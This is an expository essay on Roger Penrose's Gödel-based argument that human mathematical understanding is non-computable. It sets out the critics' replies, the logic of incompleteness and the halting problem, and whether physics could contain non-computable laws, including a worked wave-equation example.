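# Can a materialist accept non-algorithmic human reasoning? Penrose, his critics and the burden of proof

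## What "algorithmic", "sound" and "materialist" mean in this debate

Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist and Nobel laureate, has argued since the late 1980s that human mathematical understanding does something no computer program could reproduce. He made the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), relying mainly on the incompleteness theorem, a result in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had already used the same theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. Penrose thinks that brains do something non-computable because physics does, so unlike many people who deny that the mind is a computer, he doesn't appeal to a soul. Most of the logicians, philosophers and computer scientists who have replied to him think the argument fails. They disagree about where it fails, and much of that disagreement depends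 on what a few technical words mean.

### Exact laws and computable laws

Penrose's combination of views looks unstable at first. Brains are physical objects, physical objects obey exact mathematical laws, and a computer with unlimited time and memory can presumably work out what those laws entail. It seems to follow that a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, including a mathematician's written proofs, and that anyone who denies this must believe that something beyond physics affects the brain. According to *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, a paper on Penrose's argument, the mainstream scientific view is that classical and quantum physics govern the brain, so an idealised computer should be able to simulate its overt behaviour to any accuracy.

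Penrose rejects the step about computers. Summarising his first book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) objected that "well-defined mathematical" does not in itself imply "computable". A law may fix exactly what happens next even if no procedure exists for working it out. *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (Penrose, 1996) briefly illustrates this with a toy universe based on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists. At its hundredth tick, for example, such a universe might turn left if the hundredth equation on some list has a solution, and right if it has none. Its future is mathematically fixed, yet no computer could predict all of it. Penrose does not suggest that the real laws look like this.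 The example shows only that "physical law is exact" and "physical law is computable" are separate claims, and that the puzzle depends on the second.

Penrose thinks that known physics is computable for the relevant purposes, so he has to look for the non-computable ingredient in a theory nobody has yet found. He expects new physics, though *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that non-computable brain processes do not logically require it. Even if the brain were non-computable, the mind might still be computable. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, gives the example of a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single bit. He says the differential equations that describe it are probably uncomputable, yet engineers build ordinary digital computers out of flip-flops.

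Materialism here means the view that minds depend wholly on physical things obeying physical laws, whether or not those laws are computable. Penrose is a materialist by this definition, because he holds that mental states depend on the same laws that govern inanimate objects. Commentators still disagree about the label. The philosopher Rubén Herce (2017), in *Non-locality of the phenomenon of consciousness according to Roger Penrose*, classes him as a naturalist and even a physicalist, whereas John Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, calls him a dualist. They disagree partly because nobody has clearly defined "physical". In *Shadows of the Mind*, a mostly hostile review in the London Review of Books, Owen Flanagan admits that his own materialism is "promissory", since materialists do not agree on what separates natural properties from those too weird to count.

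The other source of trouble is Penrose's Platonism, his belief that mathematical truths hold whether or not anyone thinks them. Herce complains that a Platonic world is no more open to scientific test than the non-scientific views of mind that Penrose rejects. That seems a fair criticism of his metaphysics, but his argument from Gödel needs much less. In a reply to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) says that he requires only that certain simple statements about computations be definitely true or false. He also denies that mathematicians have mystical contact with Plato's world, an idea some readers took from his first book. He says he meant ordinary understanding, available to anyone who thinks. By his own account, he had been close to what we now call strong AI, and a "rationalistic atheistic anti-mystic", until a Cambridge lecture course on logic changed his mind in the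 early 1950s.

### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone can follow step by step without judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing made the idea precise with the Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. Logicians accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, on strong evidence but without a formal proof. A question or a process is computable if some algorithm gives the right result, however long that takes.

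Penrose uses "algorithm", "computation" and "action of a Turing machine" interchangeably. He includes both top-down algorithms, which follow a procedure already known to solve the problem, and bottom-up ones, which learn from experience and gradually improve. An artificial neural network is therefore algorithmic in his sense, even though no programmer wrote the rules it ends up with. Quantum computers are also algorithmic for the purposes of this debate, because an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything they can. So the fact that people learn, improvise or change their methods is not an objection to computationalism.

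Some computations never finish. We can see that a program told to find an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will search for ever, because two even numbers always add up to an even number. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program with any input and correctly reports whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists, using a diagonal argument that Penrose later adapted to mathematicians' reasoning.

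The impossibility applies to the infinite family of programs as a whole, not to any single program. For any one program, the answer is either "stops" or "runs for ever", and a trivial program that always prints that answer gets it right. So no single feat of insight can show that a mind is non-computable. A summary of *Shadows of the Mind* at the Gifford Archives mistakenly presents a single theorem as beyond computation, namely Lagrange's theorem, proved in 1770, that every natural number is the sum of four squares. Checking the numbers one after another would never end, but a program that searches for proofs would find one in a finite time, because the theorem follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

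Penrose calls statements of the form "this computation never halts" P-sentences, and logicians call them Π₁ sentences. Lagrange's theorem and the sentence at the centre of Gödel's proof are both examples.

### How Gödel's sentence works

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and logic. PA has a few axioms that define how the arithmetic symbols behave, and a principle of induction: if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it.

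A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system F containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truth. Gödel proved this by constructing such a truth, the Gödel sentence G(F).

We can turn formulas into numbers by assigning a number to each symbol and coding a string of symbols numbered *a*, *b*, *c* as 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c*, continuing through the primes for longer strings. Factorising the result recovers the string. A proof is a list of strings, so we can code it as a number in the same way. Because checking a proof is mechanical, the relation "*m* is the code of a PA proof of the sentence with code *n*" is computable, and the language of PA has a formula for it, Prf(*m*, *n*). For any two particular numbers, PA proves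 this formula when the relation holds and proves its negation when it does not.

Next comes the self-reference. Take a formula with one blank in it, look up its code, and write that very code into the blank. Let *s*(*x*) be the code of the sentence that results when the formula we started from has code *x*. Now consider the formula

D(*x*): for every *m*, not Prf(*m*, *s*(*x*)).

This formula has its own code, *d*. The Gödel sentence G(PA) is D(*d*). It is literally a claim about numbers, namely that no number codes a PA proof of the sentence whose code is *s*(*d*). But the sentence whose code is *s*(*d*) is D(*d*), which is G(PA) itself. So G(PA) is true exactly when PA does not prove it.

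Suppose that PA proved G(PA). The proof would have some code, *p*, and PA could confirm by calculation that Prf(*p*, *s*(*d*)). But G(PA) implies that *p* is not the code of any such proof, so PA would also prove the negation of Prf(*p*, *s*(*d*)). So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G(PA), and G(PA) is true.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from the argument in the last paragraph. That argument is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves the conditional "if PA is consistent, then G(PA)". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(PA), which we have just seen a consistent PA cannot do. Hence no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The converse of the conditional also holds. If G(PA) is true, PA does not prove it, and PA must then be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. G(PA) and the consistency of PA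 are therefore equivalent, which is why Penrose can describe G(F) as asserting that F is consistent.

A stronger system can prove G(PA). Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) does so easily, but it has an unprovable Gödel sentence of its own. A mathematician who asserts "if PA is consistent, then G(PA) is true" has not outdone PA, since PA proves the same conditional. Any advantage has to come from the further conviction that PA *is* consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues similarly that if a sound system F captured our reasoning, we should expect to be able to prove the corresponding conditional for F, but not G(F) or the consistency of F.

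### Why soundness is more than consistency

Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a system can be consistent without being sound. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove G(PA), so adding the negation of G(PA) to PA as an axiom produces another consistent system. That system is unsound because the new axiom is false.

A consistent system with enough arithmetic proves no false P-sentence. Suppose that F proves "this computation never halts" when the computation in fact halts after a million steps. Those steps can be written out as a proof in F that the computation halts, so F is inconsistent. Penrose relies on this result. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman criticized logical details in *Shadows of the Mind* and objected, among other things, that the word "sound" meant different things in different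 chapters. Penrose agreed that he should have been more careful, but replied that his Gödelian arguments need only the weaker sense, truth as regards P-sentences.

He conceded another mistake at the same time. The first two printings of *Shadows* used the claim that a system is omega-consistent, a condition stronger than consistency, where G(F) belonged, and wrongly treated that claim as a P-sentence. Later printings use G(F), and the argument still seems to work. Even so, the mistake is a reason to read "sound", "consistent" and "true" in this literature with some suspicion.

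### Treating a program as a formal system

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, but computationalism is about programs, and a program that imitates a mathematician need not contain anything resembling axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts Lucas's direct way of connecting the two. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. If we write a symbol for each of its states and a rule for each transition between states, the record of a run becomes a formal proof, with the machine's arithmetical outputs as the theorems.

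A more general route relies on a lemma of the logician William Craig. Suppose a program endlessly prints arithmetical sentences, which we want to use as axioms. A machine must be able to tell whether any given sentence is an axiom, but it can't do so just by waiting for the program to print it, because that may never happen. Craig's solution is to replace the nth printed sentence with n copies of it joined by "and", so the fifth sentence is repeated five times. The machine can then test a candidate axiom by counting the copies, running the program until it has printed that many sentences, and comparing the last one with the repeated sentence. Adding the ordinary rules of logic gives a formal system whose theorems are the program's outputs and everything that follows from them.

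So Gödel's theorem applies to every program of this sort, including a simulation of a whole brain that finally prints "yes" or "no" to each sentence, provided the corresponding system is consistent. If the program ever prints two sentences that contradict each other, the system proves everything, because it is closed under logical deduction, and the theorem no longer applies. As Chalmers stresses, the system's axioms and rules may also be about as complicated as the original program, and nobody may be able to tell by inspecting them whether they are sound. Penrose's critics have relied heavily on both facts.

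### What "non-algorithmic" can mean

In the strict sense, a task is non-algorithmic if no algorithm for it exists, not even a slow or undiscovered one. Only this sense conflicts with computationalism. People also use the word loosely, for tasks whose only known algorithms are too slow to be practical, or for tasks a person does without being aware of following any rules.

Chess is an example of the first kind of drift. It is a finite game, so an algorithm that searches every possible continuation would play it perfectly. The universe is too small and too short-lived to run that algorithm, which makes perfect play infeasible but still computable. In his 1990 summary Penrose contrasted the deep calculation of chess computers with the "intuitive judgements" of human players. In his 1996 reply he cited a set of chess problems, composed to be easy for people and hard for computers or the reverse,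 that had distinguished the two almost completely. The results may well reflect differences in method between people and the programs of the time, but they cannot show that anything in human chess is non-computable.

Awareness is an equally poor guide to whether reasoning is algorithmic. A mathematician who suddenly sees that a theorem must be true has no sense of executing a program, but the reasoning could still be algorithmic. A neural network, for example, is an algorithm even though it recognises faces without a list of rules for doing so. Flanagan argues in the London Review of Books that we are more often conscious of the product of mental work than of the process.

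One of Doyle's complaints about *The Emperor's New Mind* is that its argument for non-algorithmic human judgement fails to compel because it mixes the technical sense of "algorithmic" with senses that concern feasibility, discoverability and comprehensibility. The complaint seems right about some of Penrose's illustrations but less so about his thesis. Penrose defines non-algorithmic action as action that no computer could properly simulate, which is the strict sense, and he adds in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* that he means neither "random" nor "incomprehensible". Discoverability is the hardest of Doyle's senses to keep apart from the others, because an algorithm for human mathematics might exist even if no human could ever find or recognise it. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but finds it implausible.

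### Four positions and three questions

*Shadows of the Mind* sorts opinion about computers and consciousness into four positions, labelled A to D. According to A, all thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness. According to B, the brain's physical action produces awareness, and a computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not by itself be aware. According to C, the brain's physical action produces awareness, but no computer could properly simulate it. According to D, no physical, computational or other scientific account can explain awareness. Herce lists the thinkers Penrose associates with each position.

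| Position | Could a computer reproduce the behaviour? | Where does awareness come from? | Associated thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | The right computation | Turing |
| B | Yes | Physical action, not computation alone | Searle |
| C | No | Physical action that no computer can simulate | Penrose |
| D | Disputed | Nothing that science can explain | Gödel |

C is Penrose's own view. Unlike B, it implies that a computer-controlled robot would eventually give itself away under sufficiently long questioning. Herce distinguishes a strong form of C, which Penrose holds and which requires new physics, from a weak form, which attributes the failure of simulation to the pure randomness of quantum events.

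The charge of mysticism properly applies to position D. A reviewer for the magazine Plus described Penrose's list as running from "hard AI" to a viewpoint based on religious mysticism, while Herce says that Penrose calls D "mentalism". Penrose rejects D because he holds that consciousness must be open to scientific investigation, even if present science is inadequate.

Chalmers finds the list muddled because it runs together three questions: what it takes to *simulate* our physical action, what it takes to *evoke* awareness, and what it takes to *explain* awareness. One could answer each question by saying that computation is enough, that physics beyond computation is needed, or that even physics is not enough, which makes 27 possible combinations. A and B agree about simulation but differ about evoking awareness. C disagrees with both about simulation. D answers only the question about explanation,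 so someone who accepts it can take any position on the other two. (Herce reads D differently, as also denying that a computer could simulate the mind.) Chalmers himself combines A with D. He thinks the right computation would produce both human behaviour and consciousness, but that neither computation nor physics alone would explain why the consciousness was there.

If he is right, arguing for C does nothing to refute D. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes a similar point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He sees no reason to believe that the brain has powers beyond any Turing machine, and he cannot see how such powers would help explain why there is experience at all. Penrose accepts the distinctions but thinks they matter more to philosophers than to scientists. He says a scientist will suspect that whatever reproduces all the outward effects of consciousness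 is conscious, and will find it hard to see what could count as an explanation other than a theory that in principle yields a simulation. He would therefore expect computation to suffice for all three or for none.

That disagreement does not affect the argument from Gödel, which concerns only simulation. Penrose describes the arguments in *Shadows* as almost entirely concerned with the "simulate" issue. The question is whether any program could reach the mathematical judgements that humans reach, regardless of what, if anything, it would be like to be that program.

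## Penrose's argument that mathematical judgement is not algorithmic

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose supposes that a single program contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. He argues that anyone who knew this program to be reliable would also know of an endless computation that the program fails to identify. The proof is a few lines long and uses Turing's technique of applying a program to itself.

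### A computation that examines itself

A program is a finite text, so we can put all the programs that take a single whole number as input into one numbered list. We write C_q(n) for the computation that program number *q* performs on the number *n*. Let A be a program that takes two numbers, *q* and *n*, and halts only if C_q(n) never halts. If A halts, we therefore know that C_q(n) runs for ever. A programmer can make any program that prints verdicts behave this way by having it stop after the verdict "runs for ever" and loop in all other cases. For example, if program number *q* ignores its input and searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers, a reasonably capable A will halt on (q, n) for every *n*. On harder questions A may run for ever, so we can conclude nothing from its failure to halt.

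We assume only that A is sound, meaning that if A halts on (q, n), then C_q(n) never halts. Then, as Feferman restates Penrose's theorem, there is a number *k* such that C_k(k) never halts and A does not halt on (k, k).

1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) halts only if program number *n* runs for ever on its own number.
2. A(n, n) depends on one number, because a program can copy a single input and hand both copies to A. That makes it a program with one input, so it appears somewhere in our list. Call its position *k*. For every *n*, A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
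3. Now let *n* be *k*. A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
4. Suppose that A(k, k) halts. Because A is sound, C_k(k) never halts. But the two are the same computation, which cannot both halt and not halt. So A(k, k) never halts.
5. It follows that C_k(k) never halts either. This is exactly the type of fact that A's halting certifies, and on (k, k) A does not halt.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that C_k(k) never stops. The example is explicit because we can work out *k* from the text of A. Feferman does not dispute Penrose's statement of the theorem, which he considers very close to a general form of Gödel's result that the logician Stephen Kleene established in 1943.

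If we add an instruction that makes A halt on (k, k), the new program is still sound, but the same proof yields a different number and another endless computation that the program misses. A programmer could try to automate these repairs. In his 1990 reply to critics, Penrose considered a formal system F* that has all the rules of F and one more, which takes any finite set of theorems, treats them as axioms and adds their Gödel sentence to the theorems. We can apply this rule to its own results as often as we like. If F is sound then so is F*, yet G(F*) is not a theorem of F*.

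Doyle had objected that computers can carry out this sort of reflection as easily as ordinary deduction. He is right about any particular rule someone writes down, though Penrose is correct that no such rule completes the process. It doesn't follow that people can complete it, since, as Chalmers pointed out in a 1990 commentary, we are finite and cannot continue it indefinitely either.

Another commentator, Kentridge, objected that Penrose had shown only that people can do better than one particular algorithm, not better than all of them. Penrose answered with Euclid's proof that there is no greatest prime. If someone proposes *n* as the greatest prime, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, plus 1, has a prime factor larger than *n*. The same method refutes every candidate, and Penrose says that his own method does the same for algorithms. The comparison is fair up to a point,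 but Euclid doesn't need to know anything special about *n*, whereas we cannot conclude that C_k(k) is endless unless we already know that A is sound.

*Shadows* therefore concludes only, at this stage, that mathematicians do not ascertain truth by using a "knowably sound algorithm". Penrose remarked in 1996 that none of the nine critics he was answering had disputed this. In *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995), the computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of those critics, calls the reasoning convincing but "a bit anticlimactic", because he thinks no sane person supposes that mathematicians use a sound algorithm. Chalmers is willing to grant that our reasoning is fundamentally sound, but still sees no threat to computationalism, because our reasoning might be a sound algorithm that we cannot recognise as sound. Penrose had already tried to rule this out in *The Emperor's New Mind*.

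### From one mathematician to all of them

Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to a single mind and any machine proposed as a model of it. Penrose thinks this does not yet produce a contradiction. If a mathematician's judgements come from some formal system F, then its Gödel sentence, G(F), is a truth she cannot reach, but she cannot know what F is, let alone that it is valid. Paul Benacerraf made a similar objection to Lucas in 1967. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the system might be so complex that we could never construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help construct it. Penrose goes further and applies the argument to the whole mathematical community.

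Penrose argues by reduction to absurdity. He assumes that mathematicians judge truth by algorithms, perhaps a different one for each person. Mathematical arguments can be communicated, so a correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince another once she fully understands it. The same is true of Gödel's reasoning, since anyone who accepts that a system's axioms and rules yield only truths must also accept its Gödel sentence. Penrose infers that all the individual algorithms are equivalent to a single formal system, which he later called X. Mathematicians could never know that X was the system they used. If they did, they would construct its Gödel sentence, G(X), and accept it as true, although X cannot prove it. So X would have to be so complicated or obscure that they could never know it to be valid.

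Penrose finds this absurd. He says that mathematicians do not accept the authority of rules they can never hope to understand, and that each step of a proof must reduce, in principle, to something simple and obvious. He denies that mathematical truth is "a horrendously complicated dogma whose validity is beyond our comprehension". He concludes that mathematicians do not ascertain truth merely by using an algorithm, and describes the argument as "as blatant a reductio ad absurdum as we can hope to achieve", short of an actual mathematical proof. It falls short of proof because the last step is a judgement about what mathematics is like, not a logical deduction. In his reply to the commentators, he said he had never claimed that X was mathematically impossible, only that it was exceedingly unlikely.

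Penrose's main advance on Lucas is his appeal to the mathematical community. One person might well have a private, unfathomable way of arriving at theorems, but this is harder to believe of a standard that people teach, publish and check in the open. (Penrose does not suggest that the community could be non-algorithmic while its members were all algorithmic.) In 1996 he complained that critics kept turning his argument back into one about whether he personally could discover his own algorithm, because that made it look more ridiculous.

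After this move, however, the argument works only if all mathematicians share X, X stays the same while they think about it, and X is the kind of thing whose validity they could recognise.

### How much mathematicians agree

Penrose's evidence for a shared standard is that mathematicians agree about proofs. The logician Martin Davis explained this agreement differently in 1990. A machine can check a proof in elementary logic, so people who start from the same axioms should be expected to agree about what follows from them. Another logician, George Boolos, added that mathematicians' ready acceptance of a new theorem may show only that they see it follows from the rest of accepted mathematics.

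Mathematicians agree less about which axioms to start from. Chalmers thought that a universal algorithm was perhaps plausible for number theory and similar subjects, but not for the more abstract parts of set theory and logic. Some mathematicians "see" that the axiom of choice is true, and others "see" that it is false. This axiom says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one member can be chosen from each, even if nobody can state a rule for choosing. Opinion is more divided about the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Chalmers concluded that any universal algorithm would be fuzzy, and that "a fuzzy algorithm cannot be Godelized".

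Penrose relies on proofs reducing to obvious steps, but McDermott points out that mathematicians can disagree about what is obvious, even in ordinary proofs. He describes a flyer for the *Mathematical Intelligencer* that quoted one mathematician's attack on another's published proof. The attacker objected to the author's claim that certain lemmas were obvious, not to the author's logical system. McDermott accepts that mathematicians all agree in principle, but implies that they don't always agree in practice.

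Penrose can concede much of this because his argument needs only P-sentences, which are claims that some computation never halts, and the continuum hypothesis is not one. He also allows that there may be several ideal standards of proof, provided that they don't contradict each other about P-sentences. This largely answers the example of the continuum hypothesis, but some fuzziness remains, because the consistency of a formal system is itself a P-sentence. Davis expected most mathematicians to accept the Gödel sentence of ordinary set theory, but most experts to be very cautious once someone added axioms asserting the existence of very large infinite sets. Penrose concedes that a mathematician's attitude to such sets may influence which P-sentences she believes, but he sees no serious threat to his conclusion.

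Someone could try to restore a single standard by pooling the different ones and counting a P-sentence as established if any of them establishes it. If every standard in the pool proves only true P-sentences, so does the pool, and Gödel's theorem applies to it. But a mathematician who trusts only the weaker axioms has no reason to trust the pool, and so no reason to accept its Gödel sentence.

The computationalist does not need mathematicians to agree. A simulation of all of them, including their disagreements, would still be a definite program. The objection from disagreement therefore does not show that Gödel's theorem cannot apply to a computational community, though it does count against Penrose's further claim that there would be one system whose principles every mathematician accepts.

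### Standards that change with learning

Doyle attacked the assumption that the shared standard stays fixed. Penrose had argued that mathematicians agree about proofs once they comprehend them, but such agreement hardly rules out a standard that evolves, perhaps by an algorithm, as they gain information and experience. Suppose that mathematicians' judgements now match a system F, and that they study F, come to trust it and accept G(F). By then their judgements match some stronger system, which may well prove G(F), so there is no longer a contradiction. Doyle noted that intuitionists, who accept a proof that something exists only if it shows how to construct it, also think that mathematical understanding changes over time. He thought that Penrose begged the question in dismissing them.

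Penrose replied that a program that learns is still an algorithm. He argued that information from its environment makes no difference in principle, since a Turing machine also reads its input from a tape. We can therefore treat the learner and a computable environment as one program, and collect every arithmetical sentence that the learner will ever endorse. If the collection is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the learner will never endorse.

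This correctly answers the idea that learning lets a machine escape Gödel's theorem, but it makes X much harder to recognise. X now has to include every standard that mathematicians will ever come to accept, and the argument reaches a contradiction only if they at some point see that all of X is sound. Understanding every proof available today would not be enough. A mathematician in 1800 who had mastered all the proofs of her time could not have vouched for the axioms of set theory, which nobody had yet stated.

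Penrose's argument faces a further difficulty if we use information from the environment. Chalmers imagines that we investigate our brains and discover which system F captures our reasoning. We would then be using perceptual information that F does not provide. A reasoner can learn from outside F that F is consistent, and hence that G(F) is true, without contradiction. Penrose's argument requires F to yield this knowledge from its own resources, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that we could discover by introspection which formal system we are.

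### Simple steps and unreadable programs

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield granted that if our arithmetical judgements were those of a Turing machine, its table of rules would have to be too complex for us to survey. Penrose says that this is incompatible with the way mathematics builds on simple and obvious steps. Butterfield called that a non sequitur, because our standards of proof could be rigorous even if we could not survey the table.

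He distinguishes the rules used in a proof from the rules that govern the neurons of someone who understands it. A child can understand that adding 1 to each of two equal numbers gives equal results, and this rule may appear as a single line in a proof. But nobody could work out from the proof which rules govern the child's neurons as she understands it. Computationalists claim that an algorithm could reproduce the work of the neurons, not that mathematicians consult the algorithm or cite its instructions as reasons for believing a theorem.

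*Shadows* tries to bring the two kinds of rule together. As Chalmers reports the argument, F consists of axioms and rules of inference. If F yields the axioms as truths, so can we, and our reasoning is very unlikely to rely on rules we regard as "fundamentally dubious". We should therefore be able to see that F is sound. Chalmers replies that F need not be a tidy logical system, since it might come from a simulation of a whole brain. The rules extracted from such a program using Craig's lemma may be too complex for us to judge, but that doesn't mean we regard them as dubious.

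The computationalist also doesn't have to claim that everyday mathematics is obscure. Chalmers suggests that we can see that our everyday methods are sound, and that any hidden procedure may matter only when people repeat Gödel's step through longer and longer infinite sequences of systems. Someone might reliably use a rule for doing this without being able to analyse why it was valid. If so, the fact that ordinary proofs can be reduced to obvious steps is weak evidence against X.

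Feferman has more sympathy with Penrose's picture of mathematical work. He says it would be ridiculous to think that mathematicians find proofs by mechanically generating one after another until the right statement turns up. They rely on heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and only afterwards do they have a proof that a machine could in principle check. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says the argument from Gödel does not strengthen that conviction. Penrose wants to show something stronger, that an algorithm could not even represent mathematical thought.

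Penrose was aware of the possibility, suggested by Butterfield's objection, that mathematicians think they are relying on obvious steps when they are actually following the algorithm X. He asks how X could have arisen, since natural selection might have favoured ancestors who were good at designing mammoth traps but could hardly have favoured an algorithm for abstract mathematics. In his 1996 reply he adds that X would have to be powerful enough to deal with questions that ZF cannot settle, such as ZF's own Gödel sentence, and no such question affected our ancestors' survival. He thinks it more likely that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, which mathematicians now apply to their own subject.

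Penrose's evolutionary objection is reasonable against an algorithm that evolved specifically for mathematics. It is much less effective against a general algorithm for learning and reasoning, which could have helped people build traps long before they used it to prove theorems. Penrose denies that understanding could be algorithmic, but he bases that denial on his argument from Gödel. The evolutionary objection therefore gives that argument little independent support.

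*Shadows* also considers whether engineers could produce X deliberately. They might build mathematical robots with neural networks, artificial evolution and simulated environments, and the robots might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Penrose points out that the procedures for building them would still be known. From these procedures, one should in principle be able to construct a formal system that generates all the P-sentences the robots would mark as unassailably true. The robots could study this system without reading their own programs.

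This avoids much of Butterfield's objection, since the robots need to understand only how they came about. But even a complete account of their manufacture would not establish that everything they marked as unassailable was true. They would have to trust their own most confident judgements to conclude that. Penrose's second argument in *Shadows* tries to derive a contradiction from that trust and the supposition that a given system captures their reasoning.

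## Non-computable physics as an alternative to mysticism

If no program could reproduce mathematicians' judgements, a materialist has to conclude that something in the physical world cannot be reproduced by any program either. This is not contradictory, since an exact law need not be computable. It is harder to say whether the physics of our universe allows a non-computable law. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, compare three general claims about physics and computation, and they think the evidence has not established any of them.

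### Is the physical world computable?

Konrad Zuse, who built the first working programmable digital computer in 1941, later proposed that the universe is a digital computer. He had in mind a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together according to fixed rules. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Even so, some patterns of several hundred thousand cells behave like universal Turing machines. If Zuse is right, particles and brains are large patterns in such a grid, and Penrose is wrong, because a computer could apply the same rules.

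To support Zuse's thesis, someone would have to derive known physics from a single computation and find experimental signs of that computation. Copeland and colleagues focus instead on what the computation would run on. People first played the Game of Life with plastic counters on a Go board, and the counters had to exist before the game could start. If electrons and everything else in physics emerge from the universe's computation, its hardware must be something outside known physics. One suggestion is that the hardware consists of abstract mathematical objects, but these never change, so it is hard to see how they could carry out the steps of a computation. Copeland and colleagues believe Zuse's thesis is false but do not claim to have refuted it. Their view gives Penrose little help, since a computer might be able to simulate a universe that is not itself a computer.

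In 1980, Robin Gandy made a narrower claim about deterministic machines built from discrete parts. He assumed that the parts have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light, so that over a short time only a limited number of neighbours can affect each part. Gandy turned this idea into four axioms and proved that any machine satisfying them can calculate only what a Turing machine can, even if an unlimited number of its parts change at once. He excluded analogue systems, so his theorem would not apply to a brain whose relevant processes are continuous.

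Copeland and colleagues argue that Gandy's analysis does not cover every discrete deterministic machine. General relativity allows spacetimes in which a machine runs for ever while an observer receives all its signals within a fixed time, such as an hour. The observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the machine a program to run. If the program halts, the machine sends back a signal and the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour the observer has the right answer, whatever the program. No Turing machine can do this for every program. Gandy assumed that each stage of a machine's operation follows from the stage just before, but here a final 0 follows from an endless run, which has no last stage. István Németi and his colleagues suggest that huge, slowly rotating black holes could make such a machine possible, while other physicists and philosophers see serious obstacles.

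Penrose argues that the brain does something no Turing machine can simulate. He must therefore reject what Copeland and colleagues call the bold physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any required precision. They consider the truth of the thesis an open empirical question, but know of no evidence against it.

There are results against a stronger thesis, which Copeland and colleagues call "super-bold", that every aspect of a system's behaviour is computable, including the answers to open-ended questions such as whether the solar system is stable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from a description of the interactions between neighbouring particles, whether an idealised material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Copeland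 and colleagues take this as a hint that Penrose's thesis might even be consistent with present quantum mechanics. The hint is weak, because a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any particular finite lattice of this kind. The undecidable question is about a lattice that grows without limit, whereas a brain is finite and a mathematician answers in a finite time.

### A wave that no computer can predict

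The equation for ordinary waves in three dimensions is a more direct example. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that its solution can be non-computable even when the starting data are computable.

Take a medium in which waves travel at speed 1. It is at rest at time 0, and its displacement depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. Call this starting displacement g(r). The wave equation then gives the displacement at the centre at time *t* as

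g(t) + t × g′(t),

where g′ is the slope of g. The slope matters because the wave is focused as it converges on the centre. At time 1 the displacement there is g(1) + g′(1). We therefore want a profile whose height we can compute everywhere but whose slope at *r* = 1 we cannot.

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them in parallel by doing a few steps of each in turn. Let a(k) be the number of the *k*th program to halt, and let

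α = 2^−a(1) + 2^−a(2) + 2^−a(3) + …

This sum is a definite number, but no program can compute it to every accuracy we might choose. If one could, we could find out whether program 10 ever halts by adding up terms until the total was less than 2^−10 short of α. If program 10 had not halted by then, it never would, because its term would take the total past α. The same method would work for every program, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether any given program halts.

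Now let the starting profile be the sum, over all *k*, of the ripples

2^−a(k) × 2^−k × sin(2^k × (r − 1)).

The *k*th ripple is never higher than 2^−k, so we can compute the height of the profile to any accuracy from the first few ripples. But the slope of the *k*th ripple at *r* = 1 is 2^−a(k), because its rapid oscillation cancels the factor 2^−k. A ripple too low to affect the height noticeably can therefore still change the slope a lot. Adding up the ripples gives g(1) = 0 and g′(1) = α. (We can make the profile fade out smoothly near the centre and far away without changing these values.) So the wave has a computable starting shape and obeys an exact, deterministic law, yet its displacement at the centre at time 1 is a number that no program can compute.

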